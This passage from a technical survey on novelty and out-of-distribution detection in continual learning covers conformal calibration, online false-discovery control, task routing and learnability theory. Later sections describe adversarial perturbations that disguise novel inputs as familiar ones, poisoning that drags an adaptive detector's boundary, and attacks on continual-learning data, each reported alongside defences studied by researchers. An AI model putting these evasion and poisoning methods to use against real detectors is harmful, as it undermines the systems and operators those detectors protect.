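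A bigger problem is that the 5% limits only how often a task rejects its own inputs, not how often it accepts novel ones. If a classifier can tell mushrooms from animals with a true accuracy of 70%, it gets 15 or more out of 20 right only 42% of the time, so the animal task accepts the mushrooms in the other 58% of windows. As with distance cut-offs, each added task gives the mushrooms another chance to be accepted.

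So a weak test classifier makes every input look known. The supplement to *H2ST* seems to include an example. On CIFAR-10, a classifier with one hidden layer gave an F1 of 93.5%, but one with ten hidden layers gave 52.9%, the same score as accepting every input. Liu and colleagues think the deeper network adapted too slowly to the changing stream.

Small replay buffers cause the opposite failure. With plain replay, average F1 was 91.4% with 300 stored images per task, 86.5% with 200 and 41.0% with 40. Liu and colleagues say that a small sample represents the task poorly, but memorisation may also contribute. In a round of 10,000 inputs, the system draws each of 40 stored images about 250 times for the first task's test. A classifier that learns to recognise those images will do better than chance even when the new images come from the same task.

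### When a window mixes tasks

H2ST's decision about an input depends partly on the inputs just before it. Suppose a window of ten images contains five cats and five trucks, both from learned tasks. For the animal task, the best possible classifier compares the window with ten stored animal images, labeling everything that looks like an animal "stored" and everything else "new". It labels the ten stored images and the five trucks correctly but the five cats incorrectly. Its accuracy is 15 out of 20, so the animal task's test rejects the window. The vehicle task's test rejects it for the same reason, and the system flags familiar images as novel.

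A few novel inputs in a mostly familiar window have the opposite effect. With nine cats and one mushroom, the same classifier classifies 11 out of 20 inputs correctly, and the system accepts the mushroom as an animal. If the stream switches from cats to mushrooms, the system accepts the first four mushrooms and flags the fifth. When the cats come back, it flags the first five.

The experiments avoided most of this because inputs arrived in blocks from one task at a time. A related test in the supplement mixed the stored examples instead of the new ones, using a single classifier to compare arriving digits with examples from all the learned tasks together. The system accepted 1,920 of 2,000 known inputs after one task but only 110 of 4,000 after four, although it still flagged every novel input.

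Blocks also give H2ST an advantage over methods that judge one input at a time. If the scores of known and novel inputs are normally distributed, with means one standard deviation apart, a single score has an AUROC of 76%. Averaging ten scores from the same source raises it to 99%. Liu and colleagues didn't average the other methods' scores over a window, so some of H2ST's lead may come from having more inputs per decision. Testing in blocks helps with a camera that films one scene for minutes, but not with a service that gets unrelated photographs from thousands of users.

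### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration judges inputs one at a time and works with any distance score. The system sets aside some known inputs, the calibration set, measures their distances and ranks each new input against them. With $n$ calibration distances $d_1, \dots, d_n$, an input at distance $d$ gets the p-value

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : d_i \geq d\}}{n+1}$$

A small p-value means that few known inputs lie as far out. With 99 calibration distances and a 5% error target, the system flags an input if $p \leq 0.05$, which means that its distance exceeds the 95th smallest of the 99. This is a quantile rule with a guarantee attached. If the new input is known, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and only the last five lead to a flag. The chance of a false rejection is therefore 5%, whatever shape the distances have and however poor the score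 is. (Ties can only lower it.)

The guarantee needs at least 19 calibration images for a 5% target. With five, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, or about 17%, so the test would never flag anything.

The stated rate of false rejections is also an average over possible calibration sets. For a particular set of 99 inputs, the true rate may be higher or lower, and for nine sets in ten it falls between about 2% and 9%. The stated rate is also an average over known inputs, so a single cut-off for several tasks can still reject a far larger share of one task's inputs than of another's.

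Conformal calibration doesn't limit false acceptances. *Adaptive Scoring and Thresholding with Human Feedback for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) makes this objection to any cut-off set from known data alone. If mushrooms lie at the same distances as cats, a cut-off that rejects only 5% of the cats accepts 95% of the mushrooms.

The argument that a new known input is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration inputs depends on exchangeability, which means that reordering these inputs would not change their joint probability. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) adds a second requirement, that the calibration data stay separate from the data used to fit the model. Continual learning makes both requirements hard to meet because the only old data left are often replayed images, which the network has already trained on.

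Drift breaks exchangeability because the old network computed the calibration distances, while the current network computes the new input's distance. If the distances are normally distributed and further training pushes every cat one standard deviation farther from the stored prototype, false rejections rise from 5% to about 26%. Recomputing the calibration distances with the current network would restore the guarantee, if the system has kept the calibration images and never trained on them.

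The calibration set can also include novel inputs by mistake, a problem that *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) examines. If five of the 99 calibration images are mushrooms that lie farther out than every cat, the 95th smallest distance belongs to a mushroom. The system would then accept almost every cat and many of the mushrooms.

### Limiting false alarms over a long stream

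A detector that wrongly flags 5% of known inputs can still produce mostly false alarms. If 990 of 1,000 inputs are known and 10 are novel, a detector that catches all 10 also flags about 50 known inputs, so about 83% of its alarms are wrong. The false discovery rate is the expected share of flagged inputs that are known (counted as zero if there are no flags).

Javanmard and Montanari (2015), in *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate*, showed how to limit this rate when inputs arrive one by one and each decision is final. Their rule, LOND, flags input $i$ if its p-value is at most

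$$\alpha_i = \beta_i\,(D_{i-1} + 1), \qquad \sum_i \beta_i = \alpha$$

where $D_{i-1}$ is the number of inputs flagged so far and $\alpha$ is the target rate. The designer picks the $\beta_i$ in advance. They have to shrink, because an endless stream shares one fixed total. With a target of 5% and $\beta_i$ proportional to $1/i^2$, the level is 3.04% for the first input and 0.03% for the tenth if the system has flagged nothing. Four earlier flags would raise the tenth level fivefold, to 0.15%. The more inputs the system has flagged, the more false alarms it can afford.

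The proof is simplest for independent p-values, but conformal p-values are dependent because they all use the same calibration set. An unlucky set makes many of them too small at once. To allow for arbitrary dependence, Javanmard and Montanari divide each $\beta_i$ by $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{i}$, which makes the hundredth level about five times stricter. This correction may be unnecessary for conformal p-values. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) proves that they have a particular form of positive dependence, and according to *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025), Zrnic and colleagues proved in 2021 that LOND works under that form without the correction.

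Ma, Zou and Liu (2025), in *An Online Statistical Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, apply a generalised version of this approach, called g-LOND, to OOD detection. They prove that it keeps the false discovery rate at the chosen level however the p-values depend on each other, and report experiments that support its effectiveness.

Allowing for dependence doesn't solve the problem of drift. These guarantees still hold only if each known input's p-value is valid on its own, with at most a 5% chance of being 0.05 or below. If further training has moved the cats away from their prototype, their p-values are too small and the guarantees no longer apply.

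A system can also have a low false discovery rate while missing nearly every novel input, since one that never flags an input has a rate of zero. Javanmard and Montanari prove that the total number of flags, correct and false, grows almost in proportion to the length of the stream if novel inputs produce extremely small p-values often enough. *A Regret Perspective on Online Multiple Testing* (2026) analyses streams in which LOND's shrinking levels make the number of misses grow in proportion to the stream's length.

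Conformal p-values fit that assumption badly, because they can't fall below $1/(n+1)$. With 99 calibration images, the minimum is 1%. Under plain LOND with the levels above, the fourth input's level is at most 0.76%, even if the system flagged all three inputs before it, so the system can't flag that input or any later one, however unusual. To flag the hundredth input after no earlier flags, it would need about 330,000 calibration images. In *A Closer Look at Generalized BH Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ma, Wu and Liu (2025) propose a replacement for g-BH, a related earlier rule based on p-values, and report that the replacement does better than g-BH when the calibration set is small.

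### FiUni's batch-by-batch decisions

Some systems only need to detect when the training data have moved on to a new task. *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents FiUni, which checks for this in each batch of data used to train a language model. Like H2ST, FiUni pools evidence from several inputs, but it uses hand-chosen thresholds and isn't a significance test.

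FiUni describes a batch by how it would change the model. It runs the examples through the original pre-trained model and, in a few layers, finds the main directions of two sets of vectors: the layer's inputs, and the gradients that training sends back to its outputs. The overlap between the gradient directions of batches $i$ and $j$ is

$$s_U = \frac{1}{r}\,\lVert U_i^\top U_j \rVert_F^2$$

where the columns of $U_i$ are the $r$ main directions for batch $i$, at right angles to each other, and the double bars mean that the squared entries are added up. Identical sets of directions score 1 and perpendicular sets score 0. If each batch has two directions and they share one, with the others perpendicular, the overlap is 0.5. FiUni averages this with the same measure for the layer's inputs, then takes the highest similarity to any stored task. The original model never changes, so these descriptions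 don't drift.

FiUni compares the similarity with two thresholds. In a test on a stream of 15 text datasets, it reused an existing set of adapter weights when the similarity was 0.85 or above, created a new set when it was below 0.65, and expanded the closest existing set in between. It reused or created a set only after two consecutive batches gave the same result.

| Change in the stream | Kinds of task | FiUni's decision |
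|---|---|---|
| CB to WiC | Inference, then word meanings | New |
| WiC to COPA | Word meanings, then question answering | New |
| MNLI to CB | Both inference | Expand |
| Yelp to Amazon | Both customer reviews | Reuse |
| Within SST-2 | Film reviews throughout | Expand |

FiUni did not detect the dataset changes from MNLI to CB and from Yelp to Amazon. Han and colleagues don't count these as errors, because they define a task by what the model has to learn, and sharing weights between two sets of reviews may be the better choice. But that definition makes the detector hard to score, and they report individual transitions rather than rates of missed changes and false alarms. In a separate run on four datasets, FiUni created new weights at two changes where the training loss did not rise sharply, so it can detect changes that a detector based on the loss might miss.

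The decisions also depend on what the system has already stored. DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries, caused several expansions in the four-dataset run, when the system had little to compare it with. In the 15-dataset stream, FiUni handled some DBpedia batches by reusing weights from earlier tasks.

A batch can contain examples from two datasets here too, since the researchers joined the datasets into one continuous stream for most of the experiments. Requiring two batches to agree guards against a single odd batch, but it delays detection. After creating a set of weights, FiUni also waits at least 10 steps before creating another. With 32 examples per step, a task of 300 examples could start and end during that wait.

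FiUni's final accuracies are good for a system that isn't given task boundaries. With the language model Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 76.0% on the 15 datasets, compared with 74.2% for ELLA, the best of the other methods, which is given the boundaries. With the smaller T5-large, it averaged 68.3%, below the 70.0% of SpaRTA, which is also given the boundaries. These scores depend on FiUni's adapter design as well as its detector. Han and colleagues did not run the same adapters with the true boundaries, which would have shown how much the detector's decisions raised or lowered accuracy.

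## Errors that no choice of boundary removes, and deliberate attacks

Fixed thresholds, fitted radii and significance tests all turn a score into a decision. If a cat and a mushroom get the same score, any of these rules gives them the same decision.

Suppose the novelty scores of known inputs are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and those of novel inputs with a mean of 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is then about 76%, and the designer can choose among cut-offs like these:

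| Cut-off | Known inputs rejected (%) | Novel inputs accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31 | 31 |
| 1.0 | 16 | 50 |
| 1.64 | 5 | 74 |
| 2.33 | 1 | 91 |

The cut-off that keeps 95% of known inputs also accepts 74% of novel ones, and moving it reduces one error only by increasing the other. At score $s$, the novel density divided by the known density is $e^{s-0.5}$, which increases with $s$, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma no more complicated rule based on this score can do better than a single cut-off.

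Fitting a boundary to each task removes errors due to unequal spread, but the scores of known and novel inputs can still overlap within one task. If their means were three standard deviations apart, a cut-off 1.64 standard deviations above the known mean would accept only 9% of novel inputs. Separating the means that far requires better features or a better scoring method.

### Where the overlap comes from

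Some unseen tasks resemble learned ones. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the term near-OOD detection for such cases, and gives the example of an unseen dog breed for a system trained on other breeds. Splitting one dataset into tasks can easily produce them, which may partly explain why detection with ContLoRA's scores accepted about four in five novel images on ImageNet-R.

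The network may also have discarded the information that distinguishes the new task. Suppose two measurements describe each image, with cats at (0,0), dogs at (5,0) and mushrooms at (0,10). Only the first measurement separates cats from dogs, so a network trained on those two classes might ignore the second. It would then map mushrooms exactly onto the cat prototype, so no cut-off could separate them.

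Besides neural collapse, training on labelled classes can leave the features with fewer independent directions (*Beyond the Class Subspace*, 2026). The effect is particularly severe when all the training images come from one domain. Tight classes are not always harmful, since Momeni and colleagues improved detection by mapping images to equally spaced class targets. The danger is that novel inputs may collapse onto the same few directions as the known ones.

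Even inputs that look nothing like the learned classes can overlap with them. *A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) used handwritten digits as the known images and clothing as the novel ones. The two groups overlapped considerably along their two main directions of variation, and the largest softmax probability separated them with an AUROC of only 80%.

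### A new task or a familiar one in a new style

A pencil sketch of a cat belongs to a learned class, but it may lie farther from the cat prototype than a photograph of a lynx. If the cut-off is 5, the sketch is at distance 6 and the lynx is at 4.5, the system flags the sketch as unseen and accepts the lynx. Researchers call a change in the inputs a covariate shift and a change in the classes a semantic shift. Either can increase feature distance, so the distance alone doesn't show which one occurred.

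Tests can hide this problem. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) explain in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* that "far" novel images in the usual benchmarks differ from the training images in both class and style. A detector that relied only on style could do well on these benchmarks.

Known inputs can also drift without any new class appearing. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) set cut-offs on training data to reject 10% of known inputs. The cut-offs rejected 19.4% of known test inputs because the features varied by different amounts in the test data. The study covered 96 combinations of encoder and dataset, spanning images, text and documents.

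Whether flagging the sketch is a mistake depends on the purpose. In domain-incremental learning, where the classes stay the same but the style or setting changes with each task, a set of sketches would be a new task.

Without labels, a system can't always tell drift from novelty, even in principle. Balachandran proves this by constructing two streams. In one, the known inputs have drifted, so more of them get high novelty scores. In the other, the known inputs are unchanged, but a share $\pi$ of the stream is novel, with scores distributed exactly like the highest-scoring 10% of known inputs. The two streams have identical score distributions. If a rule keeps false rejections to $\alpha$ or less in the first stream, the share of novel inputs it can catch in the second is at most

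$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}$$

With $\alpha$ at 10%, the limit is 69% if 5% of inputs are novel and 53% if 10% are. A system with labels could catch all the novel inputs. This is a worst case, and novel inputs that score higher than known ones are easier to catch.

### What is proved about learnability

Kim and colleagues had to assume that detection is learnable in order to prove that class-incremental learning is. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, examine when that assumption holds. They measure a detector's error as

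$$R_\alpha = (1-\alpha)R_{\text{in}} + \alpha R_{\text{out}}$$

where $R_{\text{in}}$ is the error on known inputs, $R_{\text{out}}$ the error on novel ones, and $\alpha$ now stands for the share of inputs that are novel. Detection is learnable if some algorithm, trained only on known data, gets as close as one likes to the lowest error available to its family of classifiers as the data grow. It has to do so for every pair of known and novel distributions under consideration.

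In the settings they study, learnability requires that

$$\min R_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\min R_{\text{in}} + \alpha \min R_{\text{out}}$$

Strictly, these minimums are lower limits, which a classifier may approach without reaching. One classifier must be able to do as well on both kinds of input as two separate classifiers that each specialise in one kind.

This condition fails when known and novel inputs overlap. In the example with means of 0 and 1, accepting everything makes $R_{\text{in}}$ zero and rejecting everything makes $R_{\text{out}}$ zero, so the right side is zero. But with equal numbers of known and novel inputs, no cut-off has a total error below 31%. The best cut-off also depends on how common novel inputs are. It is 0.5 if they make up half the stream and 2.7 if they make up a tenth. Training data from known tasks can't show how common they will be.

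Fang and colleagues prove that detection can remain unlearnable even if known and novel inputs never overlap, under conditions that ordinary neural networks usually meet. Intuitively, any finite set of cat pictures leaves gaps, and a new class could lie in those gaps. They also find cases where detection is learnable, such as when a minimum distance separates known and novel inputs and some further conditions hold. They leave near-novel detection as an open question.

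Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability by letting the number of examples needed vary between distributions. Detection still isn't always learnable when familiar and novel inputs merely don't overlap, but it is when the gap between them is larger than a known distance $\tau$. Their learner accepts an input only if the assumptions rule out its being novel. Given such a gap, it accepts every input within $\tau$ of a training example, which is a nearest-neighbour rule with one fixed threshold. This rule never accepts a novel input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the number of examples grows.

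These theorems concern a fixed set of known data. Even if the features stay the same, learning another task can shrink the gap between known inputs and an unseen class, so a previously safe threshold may no longer be safe.

### What a batch can reveal that one input cannot

Caron and colleagues treat detection as a statistical test on a batch of $m$ inputs from one source. They use the Wasserstein distance $W$, which in its simplest form is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The test's chance of detecting a novel batch approaches 100% if $\sqrt{m}\,W$ grows without limit, but if $\sqrt{m}\,W$ shrinks to zero, the test flags novel batches no more often than its chosen false-alarm rate.

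For the two normal distributions above, $W$ is 1, so $\sqrt{m}\,W$ is 1 for a single input and 10 for a batch of 100. A system can therefore recognise 100 novel inputs as a group, even though testing them individually with a cut-off of 1.64 would accept about 74 of them. This supports pooling inputs, as H2ST does, but only if they come from the same source.

When the system has learned several tasks, the test has to compare the batch with each task separately. A batch of trucks differs from the mixture of everything the system has learned, so a test against that mixture can flag the batch as unseen even if the system has already learned trucks.

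### Small changes that move an input across the boundary

An attacker can create overlap deliberately. To disguise a novel image $x$, the attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes it score as more familiar:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \leq \epsilon} S(x+\delta)$$

No pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$, so the picture can look almost unchanged. Minimising the same score makes a known image look novel, which could overwhelm a system's operators with false alarms.

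Stoica and colleagues tested both attacks on networks trained on CIFAR-10, using six other datasets for the novel images. The table shows AUROC for limits of 2/255 and 8/255, or about 1% and 3% of the range of pixel values. The fDBD score estimates how far an image's features lie from the classifier's decision boundaries. ROSS is the researchers' defence.

| Score | Novel disguised, 2/255 (%) | Novel disguised, 8/255 (%) | Known disguised, 8/255 (%) |
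|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 57.8 | 3.8 | 27.9 |
| Energy | 55.2 | 3.2 | 20.8 |
| fDBD | 69.5 | 17.9 | 35.5 |
| ROSS with softmax probability | 77.7 | 52.7 | 52.3 |
| ROSS with fDBD | 81.0 | 58.8 | 59.1 |

For softmax probability and energy, the larger changes to novel images almost completely reversed the ranking, which no cut-off can repair.

ROSS makes 25 copies of each image with random noise added and takes the median score. If the median is high enough for a plausible known image, ROSS adds a bonus that is larger when the copies' scores agree. This helped a lot against small changes but did only slightly better than guessing against larger ones, and on CIFAR-100 its AUROC at 8/255 was below 50%. More noise improves robustness but worsens detection on unaltered images. The attacks in these tests used gradients of the original score, so an attack designed around the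 smoothing might do better.

Some defences protect against only one kind of attack. PRO, from *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), searches for the lowest score within a small neighbourhood of the image, because known images tend to have more stable scores than novel ones. In the CIFAR-10 tests, one version had an AUROC of 56% when the attack disguised known images as novel, but 11% when it disguised novel images as known.

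Distance scores are also vulnerable to attack. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024) cites a study in which a simple one-step attack cut the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by about 57%. Relative Mahalanobis distance held up better, and near-novel images were especially useful for making attacks. The survey also describes ATD, a method that trains on altered known and novel images. It improved robustness considerably and still performed well on unaltered images.

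*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) tested 16 detectors on adversarial images and found that none detected them adequately, though two based on Mahalanobis distance had partial success. This is consistent with the survey, because a distance can reveal an attack aimed at the classifier and still fail against one aimed at the distance itself.

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag a slightly altered image of a known class, such as a cat, as novel. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) objects to earlier work that did so, because it causes unnecessary alarms. The altered image still shows a cat, so a system that detects unseen tasks should not treat it as novel, though an operator may want a separate warning about tampering.

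Separate boundaries for each class offer no obvious protection, since an attacker only has to get an input inside one of them. The class with the widest boundary may be the easiest target, although Stoica and colleagues did not include prototypes or fitted radii in their main tests.

### When accepted inputs update the boundary

An adaptive boundary has a further weakness if the system revises it using inputs it has accepted, because a mushroom wrongly accepted as a cat would then be used to revise the boundary for cats.

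The effect depends on the update rule. Task A from earlier has distances with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a cut-off two standard deviations above the mean, at 5. Suppose an attacker supplies 10% of each batch, always just inside the current cut-off, and the system refits the mean and standard deviation to the batch. If the real inputs stay the same, the cut-off rises to 5.2, then 5.3, and levels off at 5.4. If the attacker supplies 20%, the cut-off never levels off, and after nine updates it passes 7, where the mushrooms were. A cut-off set $k$ standard deviations above the mean levels off only if the attacker's share is below $1/(1+k^2)$.

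A quantile rule can become stricter with each update, even without an attacker. If the system accepts 95% of known inputs and then refits the cut-off to accept 95% of those, the new cut-off accepts only 90% of known inputs. After ten such updates, it accepts 57%.

Those figures are calculations, but *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) demonstrated a related attack on real web traffic. The detector accepts requests that lie within a fixed radius of the average of recent requests. The attacker repeatedly adds points just inside this radius, on the side facing a malicious request. This shifts the average until the malicious request lies within the same radius.

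If the detector averages over a window of $n$ points, $i$ planted points can move its centre by $i/n$ radii under several simple rules for discarding old data. A detector that keeps all its data moves by at most

$$\ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

For $n = 250$, an attacker needs 750 planted points to move the ball by three radii if the detector uses a window, but at least about 4,800 if it keeps every point. Keeping every point also makes the detector slow to follow genuine changes.

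The experiment used 250 ordinary requests for training and one attack from each of 20 classes. The attacker had full control of the updates and never needed to replace more than 35% of the training points to succeed.

Limiting the attacker's share of the data works much better than slowing the updates. If the attacker supplies a share $\nu$ of the data and the detector accepts all ordinary requests, the expected shift never exceeds $\nu/(1-\nu)$ radii, however long the attack lasts. For a 5% share, the bound is about 0.05 radii. If the moving ball starts to exclude ordinary requests, the attacker's share of the accepted data rises, so Kloft and Laskov also suggest stopping updates and restoring a safe version when false alarms exceed a limit. With a 1% limit on false alarms, the bound for the same share is about 0.06 radii. To apply this limit, the operator has to know which alarms are false.

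### Self-contamination without an attacker

Balachandran compared two kinds of detector that update themselves from unlabelled inputs. One stores inputs that look known, and the other stores inputs that look novel and uses them as examples of novelty. In streams where novel inputs arrived in bursts and made up at most 10% of the total, storing novel-looking inputs lowered the average AUROC by 16.3 points compared with the same detector without updates. Storing known-looking inputs lowered it by 2.6 points. A repeat with new random seeds gave losses of 11.4 and 2.8 points.

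The detector that stored novel-looking inputs added a fixed share of every batch, even when the batch contained no novel inputs. Over 90% of its "novel" examples ended up being known inputs. If $\rho$ is the share of wrong entries already stored, the share of wrong additions closely followed a straight line, $a + b\rho$. When $b$ is below 1, the store settles at

$$\rho^* = \frac{a}{1-b}$$

or at 100% if the formula gives more. With 1% novel inputs, $a$ was 0.94 and $b$ was 0.03, which predicts 97% wrong entries. With 50% novel inputs, the values were 0.02 and 0.90, which predict 20%. So when novel inputs were rare, the main cause was the forced additions, and feedback from earlier mistakes mattered little.

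The mild loss from storing known-looking inputs is the more relevant result for a boundary updated with accepted inputs. It suggests that ordinary mistakes do not necessarily cause a collapse, though that comparison included no deliberately planted inputs. The updates also brought little benefit on these features, since adding thousands of truly known inputs changed AUROC by less than half a point.

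Contaminated memories can also recover. In *Efficient Test-time Adaptation through Candidate Verification and Divergence Shifts* (2026), each class's memory started with 16 features. Even when all 16 came from the wrong classes, the share of correct entries rose steadily as new inputs arrived. The wrong entries came from other known classes, so this is weaker evidence about mistakes involving unseen tasks.

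### Checking inputs before learning from them

A system can screen inputs before it learns from them. *STAMP* (2024) stores only inputs that it rates as reliable, balances them across classes, and uses them to adapt the model. Balachandran's defence, WARDEN, compares each candidate with a fixed reserve of known inputs, so earlier mistakes can't affect which inputs it admits later. In the standard tests, at most 11.1% of its stored novel examples were wrong. It ranks inputs with the original score, so its AUROC can't fall below that of the detector without updates.

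The proof behind WARDEN holds even if an attacker chooses the novel inputs, because the only wrong entries in a store of novel examples are known inputs, which the attacker doesn't control. The proof does not apply to a store of accepted inputs, because the wrong entries there are novel inputs, which an attacker can design to be accepted. As in conformal calibration, the reserve must also match current known inputs, which is hard to ensure when the network keeps changing.

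Disguised inputs can evade detection even when the store is clean. When Balachandran moved the features of novel inputs a quarter of the way towards the nearest known example, WARDEN's detection rate fell from 61.5% to 21.6%. Moving them halfway reduced it to 4.1%. The false rejection rate stayed at about 5%, so the usual check on false alarms would not have revealed the drop in detection.

Attackers can also corrupt the training data when the system learns a new task. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) studies an attacker who can alter one task's data but has no access to the trained model or to other tasks. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) proposes checking each task against others. It proves that learning still converges if the attacker is limited in certain ways and the number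 of poisoned tasks grows more slowly than the total number of tasks. Both papers study the trained model, but poisoned data would also distort a boundary fitted to it.

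## What the system does with an accepted or rejected input

How much a false acceptance or false rejection matters depends on what the system does next. If it accepts an input, it usually applies the matching task's adapter. If it rejects one, it can pass the input to the original model, refuse to answer, ask a person, or store the input as possible training data for a new task. It can also combine these, such as by refusing to answer and storing the input for someone to label later.

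The effect of an error can depend on what the system does with the input. Wrongly flagging a cat does almost no harm if flagged inputs go to the original model and it also recognises cats, but it wastes a reviewer's time if every flagged input goes to a person.

### How costs determine the cut-off

Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are novel, $C_A$ the cost of a false acceptance and $C_R$ the cost of a false rejection. Flagging an input with novelty score $s$ is cheaper on average than accepting it if

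$$\frac{p_{\text{novel}}(s)}{p_{\text{known}}(s)} > \frac{(1-\pi)\,C_R}{\pi\,C_A}$$

In the earlier example, where known scores have a mean of 0 and novel scores a mean of 1, the left side is $e^{s-0.5}$. The best cut-off is therefore

$$s^* = 0.5 + \ln\frac{(1-\pi)\,C_R}{\pi\,C_A}$$

If 1% of inputs are novel and both errors are equally harmful, the best cut-off is 5.1, and the system should accept practically everything. If a false acceptance is 20 times as harmful as a false rejection, the best cut-off drops to 2.1, which rejects about 2% of known inputs and accepts 86% of novel ones. The common choice of accepting 95% of known inputs minimizes expected harm here only if a false acceptance is about 30 times as harmful as a false rejection.

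Tasks with the same spread can also need different cut-offs if errors are more serious in one than in another. Accepting an unfamiliar X-ray as a familiar one may be far worse than accepting a mushroom as a cat.

### When novel inputs are rare

In the earlier stream of 1,000 inputs, 10 of them novel, a detector that still wrongly flags 5% of known inputs but catches only 80% of novel ones would raise about 58 flags, of which 8 (14%) would be correct. It would accept the other 942 inputs, including two novel ones.

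If a reviewer spends a minute on each flag, finding each novel input takes about seven minutes, which may be acceptable. If the system refused to answer flagged inputs, it would turn away 50 legitimate users to stop 8 novel requests. If it stored them as examples of a new task, 86% of those examples would belong to old tasks.

This detector prevents 8 false acceptances but adds about 50 false rejections compared with using no detector. It is worth using only if a false acceptance is more than about six times as harmful as a false rejection. If 100 of the 1,000 inputs were novel, 80 of the detector's 125 flags would be correct, and it would be worth using even if a false acceptance were slightly less harmful than a false rejection.

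### Falling back to a general model

If the system passes flagged inputs to a general model, a false rejection does fairly little harm, because the user still gets an answer. *Beyond CLIP Generalization* (Dong, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called AFA that does this. AFA builds on CLIP, the image-and-text network described earlier, which can recognise things outside the learned tasks if someone supplies their class names.

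AFA learns 11 datasets in turn, including aircraft, textures, food and handwritten digits. For each one, it clusters the frozen network's features and stores five prototypes. An image's score for a task is its average cosine similarity to that task's prototypes. If the highest score is at least 0.75, AFA uses that task's weights. Otherwise it uses a general module, a single adapter trained on every dataset in turn.

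The table shows average accuracy on datasets that the system had not yet learned.

| System | Accuracy on unlearned datasets (%) |
|---|---|
| One adapter for everything, no routing | 45.0 |
| Original CLIP | 69.4 |
| AFA without the general module | 69.3 |
| AFA | 70.3 |

Routing prevented a large loss, and the general module added a small gain. More than half of the gain over the original CLIP came from handwritten digits, on which accuracy rose from 59.4% to 64.4%. The gain did not grow as AFA learned more. Accuracy on the digits was 64.4% after both the first and the seventh dataset, which is odd because the general module trains on every dataset.

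With the fixed cut-off, AFA chose the right task for at least 99.6% of images from each learned dataset. But datasets of aircraft, food and digits are much easier to tell apart than tasks made by splitting one dataset. Dong and colleagues do not report what share of images from unlearned datasets fell below the cut-off.

### False acceptances that improved accuracy

Wang and Zhu (2026) use the same 11 datasets in *Task-Specific Knowledge Improves Generalization*, but their router needs no hand-chosen cut-off. It stores a feature distribution for each learned task and one built from ImageNet to represent all unseen tasks, then compares an image's Mahalanobis distances to these distributions. If the router treats the image as novel, the system combines the outputs of a learned adapter with those of the original CLIP.

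The router never flagged an image from a dataset the system had learned. It flagged every image in 48 of the 55 combinations of training stage and dataset not yet learned. The exceptions began when the system learned CIFAR-100. The router then accepted every handwritten digit and about 40% of the satellite photographs, and the system used the CIFAR-100 adapter for them until it learned the datasets they came from.

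These false acceptances raised accuracy. On satellite photographs, the system scored 51.8% with the router and 49.2% when the researchers treated every image from an unlearned dataset as novel. On digits, it scored 69.5% and 68.6%, respectively. Wang and Zhu suggest that CIFAR-100 covers so many categories that its adapter provides more relevant knowledge than the general ImageNet distribution.

A wrong adapter can help here because the system still chooses among the right class names. A conventional adapter with its own classification head for cats and dogs could only call a mushroom a cat or a dog. False acceptance rates alone therefore don't show how much harm a detector does.

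### What a wrong route costs

Researchers can measure how much routing errors hurt performance by comparing a router with a system that is given the correct task. Heidari and colleagues made this comparison for ContLoRA, using only inputs from learned tasks.

| Dataset | Right adapter supplied (%) | Router's first choice (%) | Router's three best choices combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 96.9 | 88.4 | 88.6 |
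| ImageNet-R | 86.2 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| 200 bird species | 89.8 | 88.1 | 87.0 |

Some misrouted images still got the right label. If the system was as accurate on correctly routed images as it was when given the right adapter, it correctly labeled about a quarter of the misrouted images on CIFAR-100 and over a third on ImageNet-R. These estimates use the routing accuracies reported earlier, about 88% on CIFAR-100 and 70% on ImageNet-R. The true shares are probably lower, because images that are hard to route may also be hard to classify.

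Combining several adapters can guard against choosing the wrong one, but the result depends on how they are weighted. In another version of ContLoRA, giving three adapters a weight of one third each raised ImageNet-R accuracy from 62.8% to 70.5%, while adding all three at full strength lowered it to 44.4%.

Bad routing can cancel the benefit of adapters. In *CE⁴L* (2026), which studies learning across first-person and external camera views, adding task adapters but choosing among them at random often made performance worse. A router based on stored task statistics performed nearly as well as one that always chose correctly.

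### One reconstruction cut-off per adapter

Routing was much less reliable in the system from *Towards Continual Motion-Language Agents* (Taetz, Bleser-Taetz and da Silva, 2026), which generates human movements from text and describes movements in words. It learns five tasks, including running, walking, and sitting and standing, and has an adapter and an autoencoder for each.

Like D-MoLE, the system sets a separate cut-off for each autoencoder's reconstruction error, in this case the mean plus two standard deviations. It uses the adapter whose autoencoder has the lowest error. If every autoencoder's error exceeds its cut-off, the system falls back to a base adapter trained beforehand on a small separate sample.

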